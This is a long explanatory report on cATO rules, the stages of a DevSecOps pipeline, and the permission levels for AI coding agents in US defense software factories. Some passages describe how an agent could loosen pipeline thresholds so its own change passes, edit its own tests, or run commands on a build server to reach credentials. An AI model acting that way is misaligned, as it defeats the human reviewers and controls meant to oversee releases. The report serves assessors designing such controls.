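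The second arrangement is safer in principle, because a second official has authority over the receiving system and could refuse a release, but that official mostly sees evidence the factory produced. If a coding agent wrote both a faulty mapping and the test that should have exposed it, the ship's side would receive a record of a passed test. The second review adds much more if the receiving side tests the software on its own data. The return channel also depends on a connection, so a ship at sea may report a fault late.

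Kessel Run probably falls under both arrangements, so knowing that it has a cATO is not enough to tell whether a particular center has to accept a particular release.

### Nobody signs for the individual release

In both situations the authorization covers the way the factory makes software, and the factory then releases whatever meets the agreed tolerances. Federal News Network explained in its report on the memo that code that passes the automated gates doesn't necessarily need another inspection. No authorizing official formally accepts the risk of an individual release, such as one that changes a runway mapping.

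An official who had to sign for each of eleven deliveries a day would soon sign without reading. Under an ordinary ATO, too, many small updates go out without a new decision because a program manager judges them insignificant. A cATO explicitly makes it the rule that updates go out without a new decision, and attaches conditions.

Rise8, Kroger's company, objects to the reasoning behind the rule. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act, the law behind ATOs, requires agencies to authorize systems, and Rise8 argues that it gives people and processes consideration "but not primacy". It says a pipeline can enforce some controls and run some scans, but by itself falls far short of an ongoing authorization. The department can answer the legal point because the system's original ATO stays in force. The practical point is harder to dismiss, because an ATO signed two years ago describes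 a system that the factory may since have replaced piece by piece.

The arrangement depends heavily on what the officials knew about the process when they accepted it. If they approved a factory in which people wrote the code, and the factory later gave much of that work to agents, the process has changed more than any single release would change it. The criteria call for the factory to document and evaluate how changes to the system or its environment affect security. Adding a coding agent should count as such a change, but no provision lists it as one, and a factory could record the agent as just another developer tool.

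### Whether continuous authorization makes software safer

According to the criteria, a cATO raises the security standard above that of a traditional ATO. A good argument for this is that attackers exploit known vulnerabilities, and a factory that can release a fix today is exposed for less time than one that has to wait months for permission. Monitoring also gives officials current information.

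Rise8 cites nearly a decade of research by DevOps Research and Assessment, a group that studies how organizations deliver software, and reports that speed, stability and security rise together in high-performing organizations. This is a correlation, and good engineers may well cause all three, so it gives little reason to expect a weak factory to become safer by releasing faster.

The usual objection is that automated evidence shows compliance rather than safety. A dashboard can be green because every scan ran and every document is current, even if the software does something its users never intended. Most of the technical evidence in the criteria is of this kind: component lists, vulnerability scans, configuration checks and attack tests. The criteria do not rely on automation alone, because the security assessment plan must cover manual code review and the scope of testing. But they set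 no minimum for how many changes a person must read, and they do not require a test at any gate of whether the output is operationally correct.

But assessors did not always exercise careful judgment under the old procedure either. Carroll calls assessments "compliance theater" when people complete checklists without understanding the risks. She describes assessors who demanded hardware documents for cloud systems or struggled with the concept of containers, and officials who treated a familiar-looking package as evidence that a system was secure. She found no benchmarks for how long ATOs take and relied on documents and practitioners' experience, so her qualitative study cannot show how common such cases are. Still, they make it doubtful that a traditional assessor would have caught the runway error.

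Continuous monitoring became a formal requirement in 2014, but Carroll calls it one of the least consistently executed parts of the framework, because it depends on the same overworked staff and needs automation that many programs never built. A factory that really meets the cATO criteria would be an exception, which is why the criteria require it to demonstrate its working dashboard.

The claim holds up best for known vulnerabilities and for attacks that leave traces. A cATO's own terms do little to change protection against errors of meaning, such as a wrong unit or a shifted time, but a cATO removes the delay in which a tester or user might have noticed the error before the software reached the field. The Department of War's 2026 instruction acknowledges part of this limit. It says automation supplies only "a portion" of the required evidence, and it still requires programs to schedule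 independent government tests of their cyber defenses.

To close the gap, Carroll proposes that once a system meets its most critical controls, AI agents should attack it continuously to find weaknesses, in place of the remaining checklist. This would probably find more security flaws than a yearly penetration test. She warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, and wants humans to oversee the agents. However, the agents would be looking for ways to break in, so they too could miss a planning tool that is secure but gives wrong results.

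### The "people" part and AI agents

The criteria were written with human staff in mind. The factory submits an organization chart with each person's role. It proves that team members are trained in secure coding, the control gates and the risk tolerances, and that everyone, regardless of rank, has gone through the same joining and leaving procedures. Teams rehearse what to do when a gate closes or someone requests higher privileges.

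Some of this transfers easily to an agent. Least privilege, the rule that each account gets only the access its work requires, applies to software accounts as well as people's accounts. The platform must already manage the access rights of every identity in its cloud environment. A factory could give the agent its own account, limit it to certain repositories and log what it does.

Other safeguards also become much weaker when agents write code. Separation of duties means that no one person can both make a change and approve it. If one agent writes the code and another agent built on the same model reviews it, they may use separate accounts but miss the same flaws. The criteria include pair programming, in which two developers work on the same code together, as a protection against insider threats, because a dishonest developer would have to deceive the other. A developer paired with an agent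 has no colleague watching, and nobody is checking the agent if the developer has stopped reading closely. Training records are even less useful, because an employee's course in secure coding provides no evidence about a model, which the vendor may replace next month.

An insider threat group chaired by a senior leader must also decide which areas to monitor and what thresholds trigger an investigation. The group could include AI agents among those areas, but the criteria do not require it to.

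Later rules have filled only part of this gap. The Department of Defense's *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) sets security requirements for people who create AI systems, covering the model and its underlying infrastructure. It helps officials authorize AI products, which is a different task from deciding what an agent may do on a software team. The 2026 instruction adds rules on human review of AI-written code and on records of the models involved, but it does not change the staffing criteria for a cATO.

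The Department of War does not appear to have published a successor to the criteria, and its online policy library still listed the 2022 memo in July 2026. The new instruction makes the department's chief information officer responsible for the security standards that software factories must meet for continuous authority to operate, so a revision that covers agents could come from that office. Until then, each authorizing official has to decide whether "people" includes agents.

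### The Army's own approval procedure

The U.S. Army's own policy, *Army Transition to Continuous Authority to Operate* (December 2024), has a different approver. The Army's chief information officer approves or denies each cATO, and the chief information security officer makes a recommendation with advice from a DevSecOps review board. The authorizing official requests the change and remains ultimately responsible for keeping the system within the requirements.

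Under the 2022 memo, only the chief information security officer of the whole department can approve a cATO. The Army policy does not include a step for sending cases to that officer, and it does not explain how the two procedures fit together. An Army cATO may therefore have only the Army's approval, and an official elsewhere who receives the software should check whether the department also approved it.

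The U.S. Army also certifies platforms and the pipelines that teams build on them, under two companion policies, *Army Development, Security, and Operations Platform Certification* (2024) and *Army Development, Security, and Operations Pipeline Certification* (2024). A system needs both certifications and an existing ATO, which may rest on reciprocity.

The Army's monitoring has to cover the control gates and thresholds in the pipeline, as well as the running system. This requirement is especially useful where agents are at work, because the monitoring could in principle record an agent loosening a threshold so that its own change could pass. That record would help only if somebody had set an alert for such an edit and the agent could not also edit the alert.

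### Changes to the wider rules since 2025

Katie Arrington, then the department's acting chief information officer, had promised to "blow up" the Risk Management Framework. In September 2025 the department released the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which MeriTalk described as its replacement. In the Department of War's announcement, Arrington called the construct a "cultural shift" with automation and continuous monitoring at its core.

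The official chart, the Department of Defense's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, however, still includes the steps of the old framework, which it assigns to five phases (design, build, test, onboard and operations). In July 2026, the department's library still listed the instruction on the old framework. A factory's existing ATO and cATO documents are therefore probably still of some use.

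The construct involves the cybersecurity service provider from the design phase. During onboarding, the provider reviews the risk and checks the critical controls. It can then connect the system fully, or connect it partly and isolate the system while investigating further. Acceptance into continuous monitoring then makes a cATO possible. In operation, a watch officer at the provider can decide to disconnect a high-risk system. Disconnection is much quicker than revoking a cATO, but it is drastic for a command system because planners lose the tool in the middle of their work. The watch officer sees security alerts but may know little about the operation in progress.

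Carroll considers the construct the most comprehensive reform so far but says it is too new to assess. She expects it to work best for applications that run in containers on established cloud platforms, which make up much of what Kessel Run and Platform One produce. It is less suited to software for ships or for field headquarters with poor network connections.

Software Fast Track, which Arrington announced on April 23, 2025, covers the approval of new software for the department's networks. It will use AI tools to shorten a process that takes months or years, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. (The Air Force's 2019 "fast-track ATO" is a separate scheme for applications on secured cloud platforms.) An approval under Software Fast Track would not by itself give a factory a cATO, but the program points to a future in which one AI system writes the code, another helps judge the evidence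 about it, and a human official sees a summary. If the two systems have similar weaknesses, the second could miss the first one's mistakes.

Section 1521 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 also puts pressure on officials by setting mandatory timelines for ATO decisions, creating an appeal procedure and requiring a written justification for delays. Carroll welcomes this because officials who refuse an ATO have so far faced no consequences for the resulting delay. However, hurried officials may rely even more on automated evidence.

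Reciprocity may change the most, if officials in practice accept shared evidence as the 2026 instruction requires. That evidence must include the remaining risks and known weaknesses. Earlier efforts to encourage reciprocity achieved little. Carroll finds that officials require different controls and paperwork even for similar systems, and the Air Force alone has had more than two dozen such officials, each aligned to a mission area. Programs often cannot discover that a reusable assessment exists, and officials have no strong incentive to trust one, so many teams build a new package and upload the old documents again by hand.

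The duplication occasionally gives a second group a reason to examine the software, and the new rule makes that much less likely. Carroll also points out that an authorization depends on how people use the software in a particular mission, so evidence about using Slapshot to plan air attacks would not fully cover using it in an evacuation. She would make acceptance automatic for many systems but exclude nuclear command and control, next-generation fighters and nuclear submarines. On that view, Rogue Blue's planning software for US Strategic Command should not be accepted on shared evidence alone.

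### How many factories have one

Surprisingly few systems have a cATO by the department's own standard. On October 24, 2024, McKeown told a conference in Washington that the department had not yet awarded any, but that he had "three really good candidates in the pipeline", MeriTalk reported. This was two and a half years after his memo and more than six years after Knausenberger's approval for Kessel Run.

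The two facts are compatible because McKeown was apparently counting department-level approvals under the 2022 rules, while Air Force officials had granted earlier ones under their own authority. Rise8 reports that most insiders saw the memo as an attempt to clean up the existing cATOs. The outcome for each of those is not public, so a factory that has advertised a cATO since before 2022 may never have passed the department's test.

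The Army had two pilot programs under way in August 2024, according to *U.S. Army Working on Delivering Continuous Authority To Operate Projects* (2024), a report from AFCEA, an association for military communications. One was for Nett Warrior, a command system that shows leaders on the ground the situation around them. A later AFCEA report, *U.S. Army Officials Launch New Way to Constantly Monitor Risks*, quotes a Department of Defense definition under which a mature organization makes traditional assessments and authorizations "redundant". That is a strong claim, because the department had barely begun to use continuous authorization.

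No later count is public. FedTech (2025) reported in November that some of the old barriers remained, including agencies' preference for doing things their own way, but Nicolas Chaillan, a former chief software officer of the Air Force, was more optimistic about cATOs than before. The reports to Congress under section 1521 may eventually provide some figures, because they must cover ATO decisions and denials.

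A factory's approval letter is a better guide to what has been authorized than the label "continuous authority to operate." The letter should show who signed it, when, and for which authorization boundary. If it predates the factory's adoption of coding agents, the official who signed it may never have considered them.

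## Following one code change from request to fielded system

An authorizing official who grants a cATO approves a way of working, so an individual change goes through only the checks in the pipeline. The Department of Defense's *DevSecOps Activities & Tools Guidebook* (2025) divides the work into ten phases, with tests and security checks between them: plan, develop, build, test, release, deliver, deploy, operate, monitor and feedback. Some activities are mandatory, but the mission owner and the authorizing official decide whether to include the rest, so two factories can follow the same ten phases and run different checks.

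Suppose this time that a human developer changes the airfield application without using AI. The application receives runway lengths in feet and converts them to metres. An allied headquarters then starts sending airfield data already in metres. The developer needs to switch off the conversion for the allied data, but she switches it off for all the data. A runway of 8,000 feet will now reach the planning tool as 8,000 metres.

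### Before the merge

A product manager turns the planners' request into a ticket. The developer opens a branch, a separate copy of the code where her edits affect nobody else. She changes the mapping file, adds a line to an infrastructure file to open a connection to the allied server, and writes a test that uses the allied data. She then commits the edits and asks a colleague to review them.

The colleague sees the changed lines and a passing test. He will catch the mistake if he remembers that the other data are in feet. Repository settings can block a merge until someone approves it, but the factory has to turn that setting on. The U.S. Army's pipeline policy gives specific requirements for scans but does not require a second developer's approval. It requires security control assessors to review "security relevant changes", but a unit conversion would probably not count, so the colleague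 may be the only other person who reads this edit.

### After the merge

The merge starts the build, in which a server turns the code into a container. Under the Army policy, builds meant for operational use must run on a certified platform. They should also be reproducible, so that the same code always produces an identical package. If a second build of the same code differs from the first, someone may have tampered with the build server.

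Automated tests come next. Unit tests check one function at a time, and integration tests check the connections between parts. The developer's own test passes because the allied data are correct. An older test with a known runway in feet, if one exists, would fail and stop the change. The Army policy requires a pipeline to have a mechanism for functional and integration tests, but that mechanism can't catch the error if the team hasn't written the right test. The department's guidebook also lists "mission-oriented developmental tests", which would be a natural place to check whether the planning tool offers a runway that is too short.

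The security scans find nothing because the wrong runway length is not a vulnerability. The pipeline then cryptographically signs the package. A valid signature shows that the package came from the holder of the factory's key and has not changed since, but not that its contents are correct, so a package with the wrong runway length still gets a valid signature.

The signed package goes into an artifact repository, which stores finished software, and then to staging, a copy of the operational environment. The guidebook puts a demonstration of the new feature in the release phase and acceptance by the operations team in the deliver phase. These two steps are probably the best remaining chances to find the error, because a planner who knows one of the airfields may notice an absurd number.

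The table shows a common arrangement, which combines the official requirements with ordinary software practice. Factories differ most in the last column.

| Stage | What happens | Who or what decides | Record left | Must a person act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Planners describe a need and the team ranks it | Product manager | Ticket | Yes |
| Branch | The developer opens a separate copy of the code | Developer | Branch name and starting version | Yes |
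| Commit | The developer records her edits | Developer, though a scan may object | Author, time and changed lines | Yes |
| Peer review | A colleague reads the edits | Colleague | Comments and approval | Only if the factory's rules demand it |
| Merge | The edits enter the shared version | Someone with merge rights, or an automatic rule | Merge entry in the repository | Not always |
| Build | A server makes the container | Build server | Build log, SBOM and provenance | No |
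| Automated tests | Tools run the software against expected results | Pass marks set in advance | Test and coverage reports | Only if a test fails |
| Security scans | Tools look for vulnerabilities, malware and exposed passwords | Severity limits, plus an assessor for some changes | Scan reports | Only for security-relevant changes and exceptions |
| Signing | The pipeline signs the package | Pipeline, with the factory's key | Signature | Usually not |
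| Artifact repository | The factory stores the package | Access rules | Version and digital fingerprint | No |
| Staging | The package runs in a copy of the real environment | Tests, and sometimes users or operations staff | Test results and any acceptance | Depends on the factory |
| Deployment | The new version replaces the old one | A release manager, or the passed gates | Deployment log | Depends on the release mode |
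| Monitoring | Tools watch for errors, overload and attacks | Alert thresholds and users | Logs, alerts and complaints | Only to respond |

People do most of their work before the merge. After the merge, a change that triggers no alarm can reach the running system without anyone looking at it, if the factory has set up the pipeline to allow that.

### Continuous delivery and continuous deployment

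Under continuous delivery, the pipeline prepares every successful change for release, but a person must start the release. Continuous deployment automatically releases every change that passes the gates, and the difference between the two may be one setting in a configuration file.

The abbreviation CI/CD is used in more than one sense. In the Department of War's 2026 instruction, "CD" stands for continuous deployment. In *DoD Enterprise DevSecOps Reference Design* (Lam and Chaillan, 2019), it stands for continuous delivery. The definition on Cloud.mil, a government site about cloud services, ends the pipeline's automated work at the deliver phase, before deployment. So when a factory says it has a CI/CD pipeline, a person may or may not have to start its releases.

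In effect, the official rules allow either automated or manual release for a command system and leave the choice to the program and its authorizing official. Under the 2026 instruction, components are to automate deployment as much as practical within law and policy. The instruction applies to national security systems as well as business software and does not reserve manual release for command systems. The Army requires every certified pipeline to support both modes. Lam and Chaillan explicitly included command and control software in the scope of their design, while Cloud.mil's definition calls for different pipelines for different types of software.

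Army pipelines add a step that could slow or stop a release. Developers must have a way to request authorization for a release, and a security control assessor must have a way to review the release before the pipeline authorizes the application. The policy pairs that review with automatic enforcement of thresholds. It doesn't clearly require an assessor to review every release, so anyone evaluating a pipeline should ask how often assessors do.

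A human release decision probably gives little protection against a wrong runway length if the release manager sees only a list of passed checks. The manager can still hold a release until planners have finished the day's air tasking order, or ask a planner to try the new version first.

### How the running system comes to match the repository

The developer's change also opened a network connection. With infrastructure as code, the rule that opens it is written in a file and goes through the same branch, review, merge and pipeline as the mapping file. This is better than letting an administrator type the rule into a live server, because it leaves a record and a colleague can read the rule first, but it also means that somebody who can merge changes to that file can change the network.

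Many cloud systems complete the route with a deployment tool that works from the repository. It typically goes like this:

1. A file in the repository describes the system the team wants, including the exact version of each container.
2. The merge, or a later automated step, changes that file to name the new version.
3. A tool inside the operational environment reads the file every few minutes and compares it with what is running.
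4. The tool finds a difference, fetches the new container and replaces the old one.
5. It checks that the new container has started and reports that the two match.

Nobody logs in to the operational system during these steps. The deployment tool holds the necessary account and uses it to carry out whatever the file describes, so write access to the repository can amount to indirect write access to the system. The description of the running system often has its own repository, separate from the application's code, and permission to edit that repository may matter more than permission to edit the code.

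Under Attested Delivery's *ADR 0006*, a design record from a civilian software project, a release counts as deployed only if the step that promotes a particular container to production succeeds and Argo CD, a widely used deployment tool, then reports the production system as both "synced" and "healthy". A policy check in the production environment can still refuse the container after the pipeline has approved it. This is a useful extra safeguard because the check sits outside the pipeline, so a person who controls the pipeline does not automatically control the check. However, a "healthy" application can still report wrong data, such as an incorrect runway length of 8,000 metres.

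Such tools can also undo an emergency fix. If an operator restores the old version by hand, the tool may detect a mismatch with the repository and reinstall the faulty version. To prevent this, the operator has to correct the repository or pause the tool.

Some settings may bypass this route. Teams sometimes switch feature flags from a separate control panel, so a function can appear at an air operations center without any merge. A reviewer should ask where each kind of setting is stored.

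### Delivery across a boundary

The department's guidebook separates "release" from "deliver" because software may pass from one authorization boundary to another between the two. This step can be trivial for a factory that runs its own products, but someone has to move the package to a classified network, a ship or a site without a connection.

A typical transfer package contains the signed container, its component list, its configuration and a digital fingerprint of each file. The package crosses to the classified network either through a cross-domain solution, a guarded link that inspects files and lets approved ones through, or on a disk that someone carries. Staff on the other side check the signature and fingerprints, scan the files again and load them into a local artifact repository. A local deployment tool can then deploy the software from there. The package must include everything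 the software needs, because the receiving network cannot download a missing library from the internet.

In this arrangement, a merge at the factory does not by itself change the fielded system, because the receiving side has its own repository and can decline the update. Steve Murphy, an engineering manager at the Navy's Forge, used the example of a phone to explain this to Breaking Defense. He said the ship should be able to receive software continuously, with its crew deciding whether to install it. This safeguard is weaker if the receiving side automates its imports, or if the crew has no practical way to judge an update and accepts them all.

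There seem to be no public figures for how long these transfers take. The delay gives people more time to find a fault before it reaches the field, but it also delays repairs. A site that rarely receives software may skip several versions and install their combined changes at once. The factory may have tested every version without testing a direct upgrade from the site's old version to the new one.

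### The Aegis updates in the Red Sea

The Navy's updates to Aegis are the best-known recent case of delivering software to ships at sea. Aegis is the combat system that US destroyers and cruisers use to track threats and direct their missiles. Updates traditionally had to wait for a maintenance period and a formal test event, and could take years to reach a ship.

One obstacle was that Aegis software and hardware came as a unit. A virtualized version can run on generic servers. By December 2023 the Navy had sent an over-the-air update to the destroyer USS Winston S. Churchill, according to C4ISRNET's *Navy certifying virtualized Aegis combat system on its first destroyer* (2023). The Navy had also completed one update of the virtualized system in days and expected to complete another in hours.

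Combat made software updates more urgent. In late 2023, Navy and contractor engineers began analyzing data from destroyers that were defending merchant ships against Houthi missiles and drones. Destroyers in the Red Sea received improvements in early 2024, according to *Aegis Leads the Way* (2024) by Lockheed Martin, which develops the system. Navy Times' *US Navy making Aegis updates, training changes based on Houthi attacks* (2024) reports that the Red Sea's atmosphere makes radar hard to set up. It also cites a Navy official who described tailoring systems to the weapons the Houthis actually used, for example by concentrating on certain speeds. By August, data from the fighting had led to quick software improvements for ships at sea, according to Aviation Week's *MDA, U.S. Navy Rapidly Updating Aegis Following Middle East Attacks* (2024).

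In a sponsored article, Lockheed Martin (2025) later described updates that engineers sent over the air to forces in the Red Sea and that the crews installed themselves. The company called this a first and said it took "a matter of days" to get from a need to a certified update. It isn't clear whether these were the same updates that destroyers received in early 2024. The case is good evidence that a factory and a contractor can change a combat system at sea within days. It is weak evidence about how well anyone checked the change, because the public accounts don't explain which tests the engineers shortened or repeated, or who approved the installation on each ship.

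The speed was more reasonable because the updates were small. The engineers did not have to wait for the next major version and could concentrate their tests on what had changed. In *The Pentagon’s Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*, Schmidt, Guertin and Robert use the 2024 Aegis update as an example of rapid adaptation but warn that each fix requires proof that it broke nothing else. They expect failures to appear often where systems connect, and they cite a Defense Science Board study that found a growing gap between fielding and testing.

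### How fast factories release

Few figures on speed are public, and most of those are claims rather than measurements. Neither Kessel Run nor Platform One appears to publish measured times from merge to operational use. The table lists the closest substitutes, including some from earlier sections.

| Organization | Figure | Date | What to bear in mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kessel Run | First product in under three months | About 2017; old | Time to build a new product, not to release a change |
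| Kessel Run | 4,000 deliveries a year | No clear date; probably several years old | Claim by a man who helped set it up, with "delivery" undefined |
| Kobayashi Maru | Two development cycles of about 90 days | August 2018 to June 2019; old | A cycle may contain many releases |
| Kobayashi Maru | Into production in "hours not days" | Undated | Directory entry without a measurement |
| Navy, virtualized Aegis | One update in days | By December 2023; nearly three years old | A single case |
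| Navy, Red Sea forces | 55 uses of a feedback loop in 15 months | To January 2025 | May include tactical advice as well as software |
| Platform One | None found | | |

The Red Sea figure comes from Defense Daily's *Red Sea Analysis Loop Proves Importance Of Navy Updates Via Over-The-Air Networks* (2025) and works out to about one use every eight days. That rate probably reflects wartime urgency more than normal practice.

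Kessel Run's figure of 4,000 deliveries is plausible. Adam Furtado, then at Kessel Run, guessed in LinearB's *Community AMA Adam Furtado and Scaling Kessel Run* that it had about 1,300 people, 400 of them developers, which would mean ten deliveries per developer per year. According to the Attested Delivery record, though, counting each move between test environments as a deployment inflates the frequency three- or fourfold. There is no evidence that Kessel Run counted this way, but if it did, the number of operational releases would be closer to 1,000 to 1,300.

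Starting points also differ. Lam and Chaillan measure lead time from when a new requirement arises until the software is in place. In GovCIO Media's *DOD Accelerates Software Modernization with Agile DevSecOps Push*, Pentagon official Rob Vietmeyer described a much shorter process in which a developer checks in code, an automatic scan lists its deficiencies, and the developer fixes them, all in perhaps less than an hour. This was a scenario rather than a measurement, and it ended well before fielding. The time from merge to operational use is the most useful measure for judging a harmful change, because that is how long people have to notice it. A reviewer can get that time from the factory's own logs.

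### Common failures and how they show

Skipped tests are easy to miss because a pipeline can report success when a test did not run. A developer may disable a test that fails at random and forget to restore it, or a configuration error may leave out a whole group. The signs are a falling number of tests, a growing number marked "skipped", or a drop in coverage (the share of the code that the tests run). The Army policy requires a mechanism to enforce coverage. It also lets the authorizing official adjust gates and thresholds, or delegate this to the program's information system security manager. Different missions can justify adjustments, but a threshold lowered just before a deadline is worth questioning. Coverage can also mislead, because a test can run the conversion code without checking the answer.

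Dependencies can become a security problem even when the team's own code stays the same. Researchers find flaws in the libraries it uses, so software that passed its scan in March may fail in June. The Army requires a new SBOM each time the pipeline runs, a check of that list for known vulnerabilities, and a check that components still receive security support. A team that has not run its pipeline for months gets no warning from it. Disconnected sites may also have old local copies of libraries and vulnerability lists, so a scan there may come back clean only because the list has no entry for the flaw.

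Drift is a growing difference between environments that should match. It can start when an administrator changes a live server in an emergency without recording it, or when one center misses an update. The usual sign is a change that works in staging but fails in operation. According to the 2026 instruction, infrastructure as code evolved to solve this problem, and a deployment tool like those described above will report or remove the mismatch. The Army also requires pipelines to tie each released version to the configuration of the application and its platform, so that investigators can reconstruct what was running. These measures do not detect differences in the data. If staging holds only allied airfields, with every runway in metres, the developer's mistake will go unnoticed until the change reaches the air operations center.

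## Establishing what AI coding agents may do in the pipeline

In the airfield example, a human developer switched off a unit conversion for the wrong data. An AI coding agent could make the same edit, but how far it could move the edit through the pipeline on its own depends on the permissions the factory gives it. There is little public evidence about those permissions. Most of it covers what officials have asked companies for or recommended to teams, and only a little describes agents at work.

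### The February 2026 call for coding tools

On February 19, 2026, the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) and the Army asked companies to propose AI coding tools for developers across the department. Officials wrote that these developers lacked "standardized, enterprise-wide access" to tools common in industry, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants AI-enabled coding tools for ‘tens of thousands’ of users*.

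The officials wanted assistants that work inside a developer's editor and agents that work from the command line, the text window where developers run programs. The tools were to help with multipart engineering tasks "with little human intervention", in DefenseScoop's words. That phrase could describe an agent that waits for a person's approval before every merge or one whose work a person sees only at the end.

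The tools had to serve tens of thousands of users and run both in ordinary clouds and on air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection. They also had to qualify for Impact Level 5 (IL5), the department's cloud service grade for the most sensitive unclassified data. IL2 covers public and low-risk information, and IL6 covers Secret data. According to a summary of Army Contracting Command's *Solicitation for AI-Enabled Software Development Coding Tools and Platforms* (2026), the tools also had to mark AI-generated code and give administrators central control and usage figures. Both requirements would have helped an assessor.

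The Army canceled this call "in its entirety" on April 20, and the department bought nothing through it. Army Contracting Command's *AI-Enabled Software Development Coding Capabilities* (2026), the cancellation notice, gives no reason. No replacement is publicly known, although the department may be buying such tools under another name or leaving the purchase to each service.

Two similar projects were separate from the call. Four days before the cancellation, the contractor Agile Defense (2026) announced a $2 million CDAO prototype contract, but it was for AI agents in general administrative and operational workflows. In December 2025, the Air Force's personnel office asked industry about "fully autonomous coding practices" for business applications (Department of the Air Force, *AI-Powered Software Development and Modernization*, 2025), but this was a request for information, not a purchase.

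### Tools, networks and users

The largest published user figure is for a different product, GenAI.mil, the department's general AI service. It has had more than 1.7 million users since December 2025, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*. The service offers versions of Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok at IL5. The features announced for ChatGPT and Grok are for planning, logistics and office documents, and do not include a coding agent.

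Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google's latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026) reported that staff had also built more than 100,000 AI agents on the service by April 2026. They used Agent Designer, a tool for people who cannot program. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* lists after-action reports and financial analysis as typical uses. These agents are not part of a software pipeline, but a developer can still paste code from any chatbot into a file, and the repository would then record only the developer's commit.

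It is less clear which models developers can use on classified networks. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026), summarizing a Defense One report, lists seven companies whose products GenAI.mil already hosts at IL6 and IL7. But in the same article, Stanley, the department's chief AI officer, says the department is still looking at higher classification levels. The list may refer to other networks.

A command system's classification does not show whether an agent worked on its code, because a team can write software on an unclassified network and then transfer the finished package to a Secret one. An agent cleared only for unclassified data could therefore write code for a Secret system, as long as nobody gave it Secret information.

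Two organizations have described how they use AI coding agents. GovCIO Media's *Federal Developers Treat AI Like a Junior Engineer* reports that Kurt Jarvis, chief technology officer of the Air Force Sustainment Center, told a conference that programmers there who used to work in pairs now pair with an AI agent. He has kept the same control gates and runs the pipeline more often. Each change is still held to the same standard, but a gate that misses a constant share of faults will let through three times as many if developers submit three times as much code of the same quality.

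The Navy's Dahlgren weapons laboratory hosts OpenAI models in its own environment. Leroy Mrozowski, who leads its software modernization, said teams reject about 70 percent of AI-generated code before it reaches production. This suggests that people there read the code, but he did not say whether he was counting lines, suggestions or whole changes, and the figure does not measure faults in the code that teams accept.

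### The department's guidance for agents

The department publishes advice for software teams on its website code.mil. The most relevant document is Code.mil's *Play: AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, from a working group on AI in software development ("play" is the site's word for a guide). It grades what an agent may do on a task:

- Level 0: give advice.
- Level 1: draft code that a person applies by hand.
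- Level 2: propose a set of edits with a test plan.
- Level 3: run commands in a sandbox, an enclosed environment with set limits.
- Level 4: open a merge request, which asks colleagues to accept a change into the shared version.
- Level 5: merge and deploy by itself.

The level applies to one task, so a developer may use Level 0 for a delicate repair and Level 2 for routine tests in the same afternoon. The working group advises against Level 5 in most environments, and using it requires formal governance and approval from senior leaders. The group recommends Level 4 at most for production deployment and prefers that people drive the process.

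Under the guidance, teams working above IL2 should stay at Levels 0 and 1 until they have established and tested their governance. A team that followed this at IL5 would start with no coding agents, but the February call asked for command-line agents at IL5 that could carry out multistep work. The two are compatible if teams move up the levels later, but the guidance does not specify who decides that a team is ready.

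Its other recommendations cover most of what an assessor would want to know:

| Subject | Recommendation | Difficulty in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Give an agent the fewest rights it needs, as for any software account, and review them regularly | A tool on a developer's machine may inherit all her rights |
| Logging | Record each agent action, the tool it used and the objective behind it | A log of thousands of actions is useful only if somebody can search it |
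| Data | Keep classified and controlled information, network addresses, machine names and access keys away from AI systems | Infrastructure files consist largely of addresses and machine names |
| Rollback | Set limits and conditions for undoing the work before the agent starts | Restoring old code does not restore data the faulty version has altered |
| Instructions | Keep the file that defines the agent's behavior under version control and restrict who may edit it | The model may fail to follow the file |

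The data rule also conflicts with an older document on the same site, Code.mil's *Play: Fundamentals for Designing an AI-Augmented Tool Chain*, which allows controlled unclassified information in government-controlled clouds at IL4 and IL5. A factory should be able to show which rule it follows.

The older guide also advises teams to freeze the model version they have tested and to be able to return to it. A vendor can update a model without notice, and the same request may then produce different code. Both are easier with a model on the factory's own servers than with a vendor's cloud service.

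An agent will probably comply with an instruction file that prohibits changes to the runway mapping, but the file can't stop it from making them. Account permissions can, because the server rejects an edit from an account that has no right to change the mapping. The working group acknowledges that no single layer is enough and also recommends automated scans, human approval and a second AI to check outputs.

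Two recommendations would help fill gaps in the rules for continuous authority to operate. First, agent instruction files and automated pipeline steps have to fit within the system's authorization boundary, or the program has to update its authority to operate. Second, programs should decide which approvals of AI-generated work need a government employee. At Kessel Run, where a vendor's staff are to write the code, that decision could determine whether any government engineer reads an agent's change before it is merged.

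All of this is advice, and the working group is still reconsidering its six levels. The site's guide to code generation was more cautious and described fully autonomous agents as "not yet ready for widespread adoption or mission-critical use". That assessment is probably old, since the guide uses Code Llama, a 2023 model, as an example.

### What each permission lets an agent change

Code.mil's scale combines merging and deployment in Level 5 and has no separate level for editing the pipeline. The table lists all three separately because the differences matter for a command system. The checks refer to ordinary software practice because setting names differ between products.

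| Permission | What the agent can change | Settings to check | Logs to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest text (Levels 0 to 2) | Nothing, until a person applies the text | The tool has no credential for the repository | Requests and answers, if the tool keeps them |
| Edit files and run commands in a workspace (Level 3) | The local copy, and anything else the workspace can reach | Network limits, shared folders and stored passwords | Commands and outgoing connections |
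| Open a merge request (Level 4) | A proposed version, and sometimes the build server | The agent's role, and the credentials that unapproved builds can use | Branches and requests from the agent's account, and their builds |
| Merge (Level 5) | The shared version, and the fielded system if release is automatic | Who may merge, how many people must approve, and who may bypass the rule | Who approved and merged each change, and whether edits followed the approval |
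| Edit pipeline definitions (no separate level) | The tests, scans and limits that apply to its own later changes | Required approvers for these files | The files' history, including removed tests and loosened limits |
| Hold deployment credentials (Level 5) | The running system, without going through the repository | Every account that the operational environment accepts | Deployments that match no approved merge |

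An agent that can open a merge request may be able to run commands on the build server, even though a person still has to accept the change. Many pipelines start a build as soon as a branch arrives and follow the pipeline definition in that branch, so the server would run any command the agent added there before anyone had read it. If the server held a password for the artifact repository at the time, the command could use it. A factory can prevent this by building unapproved branches on a separate server that holds no valuable credentials. An assessor can check this by asking the factory to submit a harmless branch that lists the names of the credentials its build can reach.

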